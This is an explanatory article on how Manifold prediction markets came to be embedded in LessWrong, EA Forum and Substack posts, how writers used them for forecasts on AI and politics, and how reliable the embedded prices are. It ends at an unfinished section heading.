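# Manifold Markets embeds on LessWrong, Substack and the EA Forum

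## How forecasts came to be placed inside posts, 2020 to 2022

Manifold, formerly Manifold Markets, is a prediction market website where people bet play money on questions about the future, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Since 2022, writers on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and Substack have been able to embed a Manifold market in a post as a live panel. The panel loads the current price each time someone opens the page, so even an old post shows the current odds, and readers who think the odds are wrong can often bet against them in the panel.

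LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, though much of the writing there is now about AI. It relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team, according to the EA Forum's article on LessWrong's history. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It shares much of its software with LessWrong. Substack hosts newsletters, which it emails to subscribers and also publishes as web pages.

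### Elicit and Metaculus

In November 2020, before Manifold existed, LessWrong launched a prediction widget with Ought, a research organisation that was building a forecasting tool called Elicit. According to Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*, a writer entered a yes-or-no question on Elicit's site and pasted its address into a post or comment, where it turned into a box. Readers could move the pointer over the box to see what other people had predicted, and click to add their own prediction, from 1% to 99%. Nobody staked anything, and the box showed the spread of individual predictions, with names attached, but no market price.

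Ought hoped that having to give a number would make readers stop now and then to ask how far they agreed with the author, and that having to phrase a claim as a question would help writers work out exactly what they were claiming. Writers could also state how confident they were and get reactions to a single claim, whereas upvotes apply to a whole post. Readers would build up a record of their predictions as they browsed. Those who linked their LessWrong and Elicit accounts (at first by emailing Ought) could check their calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 70% of the things they called 70% likely came true. Ought's larger plan was to learn how people think about the future and then automate more and more of that thinking.

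AI was among the first subjects of these forecasts. Ought's examples of the widget in use were a set of Covid forecasts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a post by Daniel Kokotajlo in which readers could put a probability on each claim. Kokotajlo's post was about "soft takeoff", the scenario in which very powerful AI arrives gradually. By 21 November, a LessWrong thread of predictions about artificial general intelligence was also using the widget.

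The same release added embeds for Metaculus, a forecasting site that collects and combines people's probabilities without any betting. These embeds took less work for the writer, because the question usually existed already. When the writer pasted its link into the editor, a panel replaced the link. Pressing Ctrl+Z brought back the plain link.

On 4 December 2020 the EA Forum announced that it supported both kinds of panel, along with YouTube videos. Until then, a Metaculus forecast had appeared on the Forum only when a reader held the pointer over a link, which didn't work on phones. The new panels appeared in the text itself. To add one, the writer had to paste the address by itself, outside any block of text, and use the Forum's standard editor. The second requirement caused people problems for years, because the panels did not work in the alternative editor for Markdown (a way of formatting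 text with typed symbols).

LessWrong's readers liked the Elicit widget but quickly found problems with it. The more serious worry was anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it. One commenter noticed this happening with the question on the page. Another pointed out that showing predictors' names would make it worse, since people tend to defer to those they respect. Within a day, a LessWrong developer wrote a setting that hid other people's predictions from readers until they had made their own.

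The other complaint was about effort. To ask a question, a writer had to remember that the feature existed, find the right page on Elicit's site, and care enough to go there and come back. One commenter predicted that this would be a major barrier and asked for a button in LessWrong's own editor, but accepted the detour for a first version. On 15 December 2021, somebody who also wanted to ask questions from inside the editor returned to Ought's announcement to praise the project, and found that the page for creating questions was down. This commenter could recall no follow-up work, and also wanted a feed of recent questions. It is unclear how long the outage lasted, but it showed that any embed works only as long as another organisation keeps the site behind it running.

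### Bets in place of clicks

That same month Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold. They had no background in prediction markets. They had won a grant for their idea from a programme run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and built the site in about two months. It launched publicly on 9 February 2022.

The principle behind Manifold is much older than the site. LessWrong's *Prediction Markets* article defines a prediction market as one that trades in assets whose final value depends on some event. In the simplest case, a YES share pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has probability *p* expects the share to pay *p* on average. At a price of *q*, their expected profit is *p* − *q*, so they have a reason to buy if they think the price is too low. If they think it is too high, they can buy a NO share for 1 −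 *q*, which pays 1 if the event does not happen, for an expected profit of *q* − *p*.

Suppose the price is 0.20 and a well-informed reader puts the chance at 0.35. By that estimate, each YES share bought at 0.20 gains 0.15 on average. Buying raises the price, and a reader who cares only about the average gain will keep buying until the price reaches 0.35 or their money runs out. Traders who think the chance is lower push the price back down. People quote the price at which nobody wants to trade further as the market's probability.

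Elicit's widget, by contrast, weighted every click equally and did not penalize foolish ones. James Grugett made a similar point about Twitter polls in Manifold's launch post, arguing that when people wager a scarce currency, those who are right have more to bet next time and those who are wrong lose influence. But a market cannot hide its forecast from readers, because bettors have to see the price to disagree with it. Market panels therefore bring back the anchoring that LessWrong had just built a setting to prevent.

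Manifold changed who asks the questions. On the existing sites, Grugett wrote, a small staff chose them and kept to topics with strict, objective criteria for the outcome. On Manifold anyone could create a market on anything, and the person who created it also resolved it, that is, decided what had happened and so who got paid. "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" was a fair question. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column, called this "something genuinely new under the sun". One of his examples was a market on whether 13177 is a prime number. It stood at 97%, and he guessed from the price alone that the answer was yes. (It is.)

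Play money kept the cost of creating a market on Manifold low. The currency is called mana, written Ṁ today and M$ in early texts. New users got some free, Ṁ1,000 according to an early Manifold guide and Ṁ500 according to the EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* page. They could buy more at Ṁ100 per US dollar and convert mana into charitable donations at the same rate. Creating a market cost Ṁ50, or half a dollar, which became the pool that the first bettors traded against, so trading could start without two people who disagreed. In an example on the Forum's page, Ṁ10 on YES in a market at about 20% buys 53 shares. The bettor collects Ṁ53, a gain of Ṁ43, if the answer turns out to be yes, and loses the Ṁ10 otherwise.

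The founders admitted that a creator might resolve a market dishonestly, and LessWrong's commenters focused on that risk. A creator could let a market rise to 90%, bet on NO from a second account, resolve it NO and collect the winnings. One commenter thought reputation would prevent this, since people would notice and avoid that creator's markets. Another answered that reputation fails where nobody can check the verdict, such as whether a stranger enjoyed Miami. Manifold replied that personal questions attract few bets, which leaves little to steal. That addresses the fear of theft fairly well, but it is less helpful to someone who finds the market in an essay whose writer may also have written the question and may judge the result.

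### Pasting a market into a post

Manifold's first supporters read and wrote on these sites. By July 2022 it had received, in addition to Alexander's grant, $1.5 million from the Future Fund and more than $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which had close ties to effective altruism. LessWrong and the EA Forum were the natural places to start embedding its markets. Sinclair Chen of Manifold announced the integration on the EA Forum on 24 May 2022, according to the forum's listing, and on LessWrong on 26 May.

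To embed a market, the writer opens or creates one on Manifold and pastes its address into the post editor. If the address matches the editor's pattern for a Manifold market, the editor replaces the link with a frame, a window in the page whose contents come from another site. When somebody opens the post, the browser gets the text from LessWrong or the Forum and the contents of the frame from Manifold, so the writer does not have to update the forecast. In the May 2022 version, readers logged in to Manifold could bet on yes-or-no questions inside the frame without leaving the post. Anyone else who tried to bet saw a Google login screen first. Embeds also worked in comments, as Chen added under the LessWrong announcement.

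Chen based the integration heavily on those the two sites already had for Elicit, Metaculus and Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global problems. Ben West reviewed the code. Adding a question to a post took somewhat less work with Manifold than with the Elicit widget. Writers still had to leave the editor to create a question, but they could instead copy one from a growing stock of other people's questions.

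The same release also gave both sites a hover preview for Manifold links. Unlike an embed, the preview leaves the link in the sentence as ordinary text and shows the probability in a small panel only when the reader points at it. This suits a passing reference, but readers miss the probability if they don't point at the link or are on a phone, where they can't hover.

Manifold Markets' help pages describe another way to embed a market on sites whose editors do not recognise the link. The writer presses the Share button under the market's graph, chooses "Embed", copies a piece of HTML (the code that web pages consist of) and pastes it into the page. This produces the same kind of live frame that LessWrong's editor creates automatically, but many sites do not let writers insert code. On Manifold itself, typing a percent sign and the name of a market produces a link that shows the live probability.

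Social networks mostly show a market as a picture. When someone shares a market on Twitter, a separate program in Manifold Markets' published code generates the image under the link, and readers can't bet in it. Metaculus offered its users a similar choice a year later. *Now You Can Share & Embed All Question Types* (christian, 2023) gave separate instructions for links that unfold into a plot on Substack and the EA Forum, for HTML code that people could paste into their own pages, and for preview images on platforms like Twitter and Slack. A screenshot never changes, so readers can't use it to check the current odds, but it is a fairly good record of what the writer saw.

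Users reported mostly small faults, some of them old. One LessWrong user could not get an embed to appear until they switched from the Markdown editor, which they thought was the default, to the other editor. The same problem had occurred in 2020. Another user saw only a text link instead of the panel and had to reload the page. On the EA Forum, the hover preview sometimes covered the link the reader was pointing at, and its box was slightly too small for its contents.

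Betting caused more annoyance. One reader who tried it opened a window that they could not close. Another got a login pop-up that closed itself without logging them in. In markets with several possible answers, users could not bet from the panel at all, and the control for showing the remaining answers did nothing. Betting was the one feature that set Manifold's panel apart from a chart. A reader whose login failed could see other people's opinions but had to open Manifold in another tab to bet.

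The feature also did not become widely known immediately. In October 2022, more than four months after the announcement, ChanaMessinger (2022) asked EA Forum users to complete a list in *What are all the things you can embed into forum posts?* Manifold markets were added only after a commenter suggested them. Another commenter noted that the Forum's user manual did not include them yet either.

### Substack

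Substack added support for Manifold embeds within a few months. The exact day is uncertain because neither company seems to have left a dated announcement. The best evidence is Nuño Sempere's forecasting newsletter for August 2022, which the EA Forum lists under 10 September. Sempere reported that Substack now had the embeds, that they looked much like the Forum's, and that readers logged in to Manifold in the same browser could bet in them directly. He presented direct betting as an advance on the Forum's version, although Chen had announced in May that Forum readers could bet without leaving the page. The login faults may explain the difference, but that is a guess.

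According to the code history of Manifold Markets, Austin Chen also made it possible to embed content from other sites on Manifold itself. On 11 August 2022 he added support for Metaculus questions, tweets and YouTube videos to the site's editor, so that people writing about a market could show a rival's forecast beside it.

Whether a link unfolds automatically can determine which forecasts a newsletter's readers see. In early 2024 *Announcing The Prediction Post*, a daily digest that set a prediction market beside each news headline, explained why every market so far had come from Manifold. Manifold had the widest variety of questions, the writer was most active there, and its markets embedded directly in Substack posts. Metaculus questions also embedded, and the writer was keeping them in reserve. Markets from Polymarket and Kalshi, two larger real-money sites, did not seem to embed, though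 Substack added Polymarket embeds later that year.

It is less clear what subscribers saw in the emailed version, because no description of it from 2022 has come to light from Substack, Manifold or a reader. Email programs generally don't load frames from other sites, so subscribers probably received a still picture of the market or a plain link to it. If it was a picture, it would have shown the probability at about the time of sending, while the one on the web page continued to change.

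## How writers on AI used Manifold markets, and where the numbers went

Writers embedded Manifold markets in their posts for different purposes. Some wanted to check their own estimate, or to have readers who disagreed bet against it. Others wanted to report what a group believed, or to get more people to think about a question. The embedded market looks the same in every case, so readers have to work out the purpose from the text.

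### Checking an estimate

Scott Alexander began citing Manifold markets before Substack supported embedding them. In mid-February 2022, he compared forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most ranged from 48% to 60%. Manifold was at 36%, although this was its biggest market, and Alexander thought the price was wrong. He spent some play money to push it up, but it quickly fell back. Russia invaded on 24 February. Because Alexander had to give the price in text and pictures, readers can still see what it was when he wrote, whereas a live embed would now show how the question resolved.

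Two years later he used a market to judge a piece of AI news. He had asked on Manifold whether AI would be able to make a pretty good full-length film by 2028. Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) that the price jumped from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI released Sora, a model that generates video from text. The jump roughly measures how much Sora surprised people who had already thought about the question. Alexander could not explain why the price had fallen in the months before. He gave both figures in the text, so the comparison still makes sense even if the market has since moved.

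Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, bet on Astral Codex Ten's yearly set of forecasting questions in 2023, winning 30 markets and losing 12. His average win and average loss were both 185 mana. The prices he paid implied that he would win about 58% of the time, and he won 71%. He worried that he deferred too much to prices, so for *2024 ACX Predictions* he wrote down his own probabilities before looking at any prediction market. He gave Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a 10% chance of losing his position that year, then found Manifold at 22%. He decided that his estimate had been too low, but he would still bet Manifold's price down to 17%, and he entered 14% on Metaculus. Khamenei kept his position through 2024. Writing the estimate first is a fairly good way to deal with anchoring, because readers can see how much the writer changed it after seeing the market.

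An EA Forum writer placed Manifold panels beside the steps of a simple model of AI's risks and rewards. A reader asked whether the model took its numbers from Manifold. The probabilities came from the writer's own calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities, not from the Manifold markets, which the writer had chosen and embedded by hand. Readers who see a live price next to a step in a calculation could easily assume that the price is an input.

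### The market on California's AI bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to set safety requirements for developers of the largest AI models. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section. Near the top, he mentioned in one sentence that he had created a market on whether it would become law.

Mowshowitz spent most of his post arguing with critics who said the bill would outlaw new open-source models. He replied that it would do essentially nothing to anyone except a handful of companies. The market could not settle that dispute, because the bill could pass or fail whichever side had read it correctly, but readers could use the market's odds to judge how likely the whole subject was to matter.

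In another LessWrong discussion of the bill, a reader did try to turn the dispute into a bet. People worried that California would use the law to make developers censor their models on subjects such as misinformation. The reader proposed a wager or a Manifold market on whether the state's new AI board would issue guidance covering such subjects. Another reader objected that non-binding guidance was a much weaker claim than a judge holding a company liable, and was told that they weren't taking the bet. The proposed wording was precise enough to bet on, but it no longer closely matched what people feared.

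The terms of Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* also left room for judgement. The bill had to become law in a "substantively similar" form, and Mowshowitz would not count a version so weakened that it did essentially nothing. He supported the bill and would have decided whether the final version qualified. The legislature amended it substantially in August, so that decision could have been hard.

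By September the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, and a LessWrong user published a post titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* The user had taken the 50% from Manifold and thought it was high, since California governors veto only about 15% of bills. Manifold shows who holds which shares, so the user could tag the three people with the largest NO positions (bets that the bill would fail) and ask for their reasons.

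One trader replied that the chance of a veto was about 80%, because Newsom had national ambitions and would not want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, who had taken the very unusual step of denouncing a state bill. Another guessed 60% and described their position as largely "an emotional hedge", so that they would at least win some mana if the bill failed. At a price of 50%, a NO share costs 0.50, so its expected profit is 0.30 for someone who thinks the bill has an 80% chance of failing and only 0.10 for someone who thinks the chance is 60%. The second trader admitted that they would have bet much less without the hedge, so their large position made them look more confident than they were. This became clear only in the conversation.

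The price then moved against the bill. Before Newsom's decision, the related questions listed on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed Mowshowitz's market at 26% and a separate market on a veto at 75%. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Mowshowitz's market resolved NO. Over the following hours, traders on Manifold argued about whether the veto message called for a stronger or a weaker law. They ended up agreeing that Newsom wanted to cover more sizes of model but fewer uses. Readers can find that argument by following the link from the February post.

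A yes-or-no market could not separate a veto from a defeat in the legislature, so traders needed additional markets. Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, a market on a similar bill, gave each of those outcomes its own probability.

### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, used Manifold mainly to draw attention to a question. In 2023, a very short LessWrong post introduced his market as arguably the most important yet run. The question was what the reason will have been if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do anything people can) turns out okay.

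Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* defines "okay" as reaching at least 20% of the value of the best possible future, without the people now alive dying or suffering another awful fate. Yudkowsky wrote fifteen possible reasons for such an outcome, labelled A to O. In one, humanity coordinates to delay AGI for long enough. In another, developers train a model on human writing and reward it for being unfailingly nice, and this works. Every price assumes an okay outcome. If the niceness answer is at 17%, traders give it a 17% chance of being the reason for that outcome. The market doesn't estimate how likely an okay outcome is.

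Yudkowsky warned readers that his market's format could mislead them, because people tend to give a possibility more probability when it is split into many parts and its rival is left whole. His ability to invent fifteen stories of success was therefore no evidence that success was likely. He also added a mocking answer in which reality is so impressed by a long list of good outcomes that it makes them more probable. That answer traded at 3% at one point.

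Much of the LessWrong discussion was about the question rather than the prices. One commenter asked why 20% of the maximum should count as okay when even a tiny fraction would be more than anyone can imagine. The reply was that the line was "arbitrary and personal". If the question was meant to make people think about what a good outcome would be, it succeeded.

Another commenter read more into the prices than they could support, rewriting each scenario as advice and adding up the corresponding prices. This gave 32% to taking language models very seriously, 20% to keeping one's day job, and 10.4% to ignoring the current excitement and planning for later decades. The comment, which appeared on the same page as the figures, also credited most of them to Metaculus, although they came from Manifold.

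Later copies of the market show that its leading answer changed at least twice. With 559 traders, the niceness answer led at 17%, and answer E, in which an AI that nobody managed to align happens to want a cheerful universe, stood at 3%. At 585 traders, E led at 33%. At 593, the niceness answer led again on Manifold, at 19%, and E had dropped out of the top three. An essay that embedded the market and discussed "the leading answer" would have been wrong for part of that time.

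Other writers thought that markets on AI catastrophe were the wrong tool. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argued that questions such as whether AI will wipe out humanity "trade more like opinion polls" because nobody would be alive to collect on YES. McDuck looked for something easier to prove wrong, starting from the observation that the worst plagues and wars are far larger than the middling ones.

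### A newsletter built around the panel

The Prediction Post, the daily digest that matched headlines with markets, is the clearest case of embeds determining which forecasts people saw. Its writer spent 30 to 60 minutes each morning looking through Google News for headlines in six categories, from world news to sport, searching Manifold for a market that added something, and writing a line or two on how the two were related.

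In late February 2024, a Manifold market page was more accurate about Sweden's bid to join NATO than a headline announcing that the country had cleared the "final hurdle". The market was still open, and its creator had noted that Hungary's president had yet to ratify the decision and that the presidency was vacant. Sweden joined in March.

When the digest's announcement reused older examples, the writer had to add the date and the odds at the time to several of them, such as 68% for a successful Moon landing on 22 February. The panels showed newer odds, which no longer matched the commentary.

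The lack of a Substack panel explains why the digest left out Polymarket and Kalshi, but not why it left out Metaculus, whose questions did embed. Embedding limited the options, and the writer chose among them based on the selection of markets and personal habit. This is one writer's account of what readers were shown, and it doesn't cover how many of them clicked through or placed a bet.

### Out of the posts

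Crossposting was the simplest way for a market to reach another site. Manifold's launch announcement on LessWrong, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold Markets*, was a copy of a post on its Substack, and Mowshowitz publishes his newsletter on both sites. A copied post keeps its text and links, and an editor that recognises Manifold's addresses can turn a link back into a live panel. A percentage that the writer typed into a sentence is copied too, but it does not update.

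At Manifest 2023, Manifold's forecasting conference, Alexander and the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews spoke about prediction markets in the news. One person commenting on Manifold's *Prediction Markets in Journalism* observed that articles cite a market as a number, perhaps with a graph, and doubted, without having figures, that this brought the sites any traffic. Another noted Matthews's remark that editors accepted a group of forecasters more readily once they held the title of senior researcher at an institute, and suggested that Manifold ask reputable organisations to create markets. An anonymous question on a play-money site lacks that institutional credibility. A journalist also has to use part of a short article to explain what a prediction market is and why anyone should trust it.

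At the start of 2026, Scott Alexander observed on Astral Codex Ten that most news sources still did not cite prediction markets, even on events that many people cared about. He still cited them, but no longer relied on Manifold for the largest AI stories. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", he measured the damage with Polymarket and Ventuals, a site where people trade on the value of private companies. In the same column, he cited Manifold on other subjects, including a 41% chance that observers would not consider the American midterm elections free and fair. He mentioned that only 25 people had forecast on that market, a detail writers usually omit when they quote a price.

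Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that the probability of AGI by 2030 is about 60% on Manifold and about 45% on Metaculus. Its summary doesn't date either figure or define AGI, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasts conflict or come from different questions at different times. The Manifold figure is typed into the page, so it won't change when the market does.

Other sites copy Manifold's data in bulk. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists markets by an account called Less Wrong on which posts will make the top fifty in the forum's annual review. One of them, with seven traders, stood at 5%. Accrue shows "$4K" beside it, which a visitor could take for dollars, although the sum is evidently in mana. The prices probably come from Manifold's public API, since nobody would collect so many small markets by hand. The same must be true of Brier.fyi, a dashboard that *Forecasting newsletter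 #6/2025* (2025) describes as comparing the record of different platforms, because that comparison needs past prices and outcomes, which a market embedded in a blog post doesn't supply in usable form.

Researchers testing AI forecasters also need many questions. In early 2024 Manifold hosted a Humans vs. Bots tournament with a Ṁ250,000 prize. One bot used a system from FutureSearch, a company building an AI forecaster. The system identifies the class of past events a question belongs to, estimates how often such events happen, and adjusts the estimate for recent news.

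FutureSearch had already run a test of its own, which *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* describes. The company did not want to wait for events to happen, so it treated the crowd's current probability as the truth. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. If the crowd's probability is *p* and the AI's forecast is *f*, the AI's expected score is

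(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

With a crowd at 0.30 and an AI at 0.40, that comes to 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The AI scores best when it matches the crowd exactly, even where the crowd is mistaken, so it can never beat the crowd on this test. It can beat typical individual forecasters, as FutureSearch reported. The company called the results very preliminary. It had found only 55 suitable questions about geopolitics in 2024 across Manifold and five other platforms, and it wanted the tournament partly to double that number.

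## What an embedded probability measures

The percentage in a Manifold panel is the price of the next very small bet. On a busy market it may reflect the judgement of hundreds of people, but the panel shows it the same way when a single trader has set it or nobody has traded at all.

### How one bet moves the price

People who bet on Manifold usually trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds the pool of YES and NO shares that the creator's fee pays for. According to Manifold's early *Guide to Market Types*, every Ṁ1 someone bets creates one YES share and one NO share. The program gives the bettor some of the shares and keeps the rest.

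A formula determines how many the bettor gets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe its simplest form, which applies to markets that open at 50%. If the pool holds *Y* YES shares and *N* NO shares, the program keeps *Y* × *N* constant, and the probability is

*N* / (*Y* + *N*).

Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, so the product is 10,000 and the probability is 50%. Someone bets Ṁ50 on YES. The program adds 50 shares of each kind, making 150 and 150, and then hands over YES shares until the product is 10,000 again. That leaves 66.7 YES shares in the pool, so the bettor gets 83.3. The probability is now 150/216.7, or about 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have moved the price only to about 52%. (These figures ignore fees.)

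The smaller pool is realistic because creating a market cost Ṁ100 when the early guide was written. When mana sold at Ṁ100 per dollar, a trader could spend fifty cents to move a market from 50% to what looks like a fairly confident forecast.

Markets that open at another probability *p* use a weighted version of the rule, which keeps *Y*ᵖ × *N*¹⁻ᵖ constant. Yes-or-no markets still worked this way in October 2025, according to *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's proposal about other kinds of market.

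Traders can be slow to correct a Manifold price, although Manifold's *Calibration* page argues that they can make more money by doing so the further the price strays from the true probability. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this correction on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought YES in a random third of the markets until the price rose five percentage points, bought NO in another third until it fell five, and left the rest alone. These bets, which had nothing to do with the questions, opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after sixty days. A smaller experiment on Manifold's short-lived real-money markets had broadly similar results.

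This is probably partly because traders learn from the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, someone who privately believes 50% and sees a price of 55% may revise their estimate to 52%, which gives them less reason to bet against the price. LessWrong users noticed the same anchoring in 2020, but here it affects the traders who are supposed to correct the price.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, 17% of the gap closed in markets with fewer traders than the median, compared with 33% in the others. Every market in the experiment had at least ten traders, so the price in a market with three is probably even easier to move.

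### Prices that nobody has checked

LessWrong's Annual Review markets show what happens when almost nobody trades. Each year the site picks about fifty of its best posts from the previous year, so the review at the end of 2025 covered posts from 2024. Whenever a post reaches 100 karma (the site's voting score), a bot opens a Manifold market on whether it will make the top fifty. Each market starts at 14%, which is about the right average, since 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma for about fifty places.

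The embedded probability is a poor estimate for many individual posts. One LessWrong author searched the markets for easy profits and found the announcement of Daniel Kahneman's death, several April Fools' jokes and the author's own report on a community survey. People had upvoted the obituary to express condolences, and it was hard to imagine anyone nominating it two years later. At a probability of 14%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.86 and pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves NO. The author typically made about ten mana for every hundred risked, and so had to be right at least eleven times for each mistake to make a profit.

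Even when traders could still convert mana to dollars, being right about a post earned only about ten cents, or $36 an hour at ten seconds per post. The author traded mostly for practice, and because the wrong prices "itched". Without such traders, a market can stay at 14% for months, and a reader can learn from that number only that the post once reached 100 karma.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a LessWrong analysis of resolved markets, counted 366 of these, of which 18% resolved YES. The count leaves out markets with fewer than three traders, but it suggests that the bot's starting value is reasonably well calibrated across the group. So good calibration doesn't guarantee that a price is informative about a particular question.

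The question may also differ from what the title suggests, because traders have to predict how the creator will resolve it. Traders in a 2022 market bet on how much of Petrov Day, an annual commemoration on LessWrong, would pass before someone pressed a button that took down the site's front page. The page went down early, but the creator decided not to count this press, which a bug had allowed. Traders who had bet based on the outage were then losing, and the creator later cancelled the market and returned everyone's mana. Another market was on whether AI would beat the best human competitive programmers before the end of 2023, but its criteria didn't name a contest or cover a company that claimed success without entering one.

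### Bets that nobody can collect

Questions about human extinction have a deeper problem, which is that traders often couldn't collect on YES. *AI Doom Markets*, a LessWrong post by Kendiukhov, listed a set of these questions and invited readers to trade. In the market on how AI would kill everyone, if it did, the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. The market on which organisation would be responsible was new and empty, and Kendiukhov warned that its probabilities were meaningless. A commenter raised the usual objection that nobody could collect on YES in many of the listed markets, and called the prices "mana-weighted polls".

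The argument is mostly right, but a market on extinction is worse than a poll in one respect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and the market is priced at 20%. In an ordinary market they would buy YES and expect a profit of 0.40 per share. But here a YES share pays out only when its owner is dead, while a NO share costs 0.80 and pays 1 in every future where anyone can spend it. Even this pessimist makes money by betting on NO, so if people cared only about winnings, the price would fall towards zero whatever they believed.

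Prices stay above zero for several reasons. Buying NO at 0.80 and collecting 1 after 25 years earns about 0.9% a year, and most traders can do better elsewhere. YES holders can profit by predicting other traders, since they can sell early if the price rises. Some people also pay to make a point. *Manifold markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the EA Forum, described a few long-term markets, often on AI extinction, where a small number of very rich users held the price where they wanted it at an almost certain loss. Such a price resembles a poll weighted by mana, except that people have to pay to give a high answer.

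Many AI questions avoid this problem. Kendiukhov's own list includes whether there will be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033, whether a military operation will try to slow AI down by 2030, and whether Yudkowsky will say that he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. A trader could collect on the last one even if Yudkowsky turned out to be right, because it depends only on what he says. Markets on laws, model releases and test scores can also pay out, as can Yudkowsky's market on why AGI turned out okay, because its winners would be alive.

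### How accurate the prices have been

Manifold checks its calibration by sampling 2% of past trades every hour from resolved yes-or-no markets with at least 15 traders. It groups trades made at similar probabilities and compares each group with how often those markets resolved YES. In one version of the page, which drew on about 90,000 trades, the Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Manifold says calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Since the sample excludes markets with fewer than 15, the score is weak evidence of how accurate the thinly traded markets that often appear in posts are.

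A short LessWrong post, *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city*, asked why prices on several sites seemed consistently closer to 50% than they should be, which gave the calibration line an S shape. A commenter explained most of it with a coin toss. In a perfect market, the price is 50% before the toss and 100% or 0% afterwards. If the chart averages the prices before and after, a toss that lands heads gets 75% and one that lands tails gets 25%, so the market looks too cautious even though its price was right at each moment. When the chart used the price at each market's midpoint instead, Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated.

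Some prices are too close to 50%, though. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Manifold on LessWrong in early 2024, gave the example of a market on whether a company's shares would reach $2 by the end of January. In a week, the number of remaining trading days fell from nine to two, but the price fell only from about 22% to 10%. By McCluskey's reasoning, it should have been around 5%. The price lagged because too few people were looking at the market each day. The pool makes the problem worse near 0% and 100%, where moving the price costs more. In the small pool described above, moving it from 50% to 55% costs about Ṁ11, and moving it from 90% to 95% costs about Ṁ136.

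*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compared prices at different stages. Three days after opening, markets overestimated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points on average, and three days before resolution by about 1. To measure how much the prices added, the author used a skill score,

1 − *B* / [*b*(1 − *b*)],

where *B* is the Brier score and *b* is the share of markets on that topic that resolved YES. A score of 0 is no better than giving *b* as the answer every time, and 1 is perfect.

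| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| LessWrong Annual Review | 366 | 18% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

These numbers are a rough guide at best. A commenter noticed that the author had excluded markets based on their resolution date and final number of traders, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. The author agreed and decided to take the post down while looking for a better method. The overestimate also comes partly from more than 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved YES.

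Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold when a Metaculus employee compared them on 64 resolved questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the same period, Metaculus's Brier score was 0.084 and Manifold's was 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. But the questions came from Metaculus's users, many were about Ukraine, Metaculus had far more forecasters on them, and Manifold was still new. The result is decent evidence that a Manifold market with few traders is less accurate than a Metaculus question with many forecasters, but weaker evidence about busy Manifold markets today.

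Comparisons between Manifold and real-money markets have produced opposite results in different elections. In 2022 a Manifold user scored the sites on ten questions about the American midterms, and Manifold beat PredictIt, a real-money market. Just before the 2024 presidential vote, Manifold and Metaculus gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance, while Polymarket and other real-money sites gave him about 60%. Trump won. Benjamin Shindel had planned to score matching markets on Manifold and Polymarket at several dates. After the election, but before the full scoring, he wrote on Manifold that Polymarket provisionally looked better because it had given Trump higher odds in basically every swing state.

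Scott Alexander argued in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that one election should hardly change anyone's mind. He had been 90% sure that the sites at 50% were right. A Trump victory was only slightly more likely if the true chance was 60%, so his confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88.

The swing states don't add much, since a single national shift moves most of them together.

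Real money doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket beat every poll-based model in the 2024 presidential race, but Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which had little trading, did worse. Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of that campaign. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports that 93% of PredictIt's markets did better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

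### The case against play money, and for it

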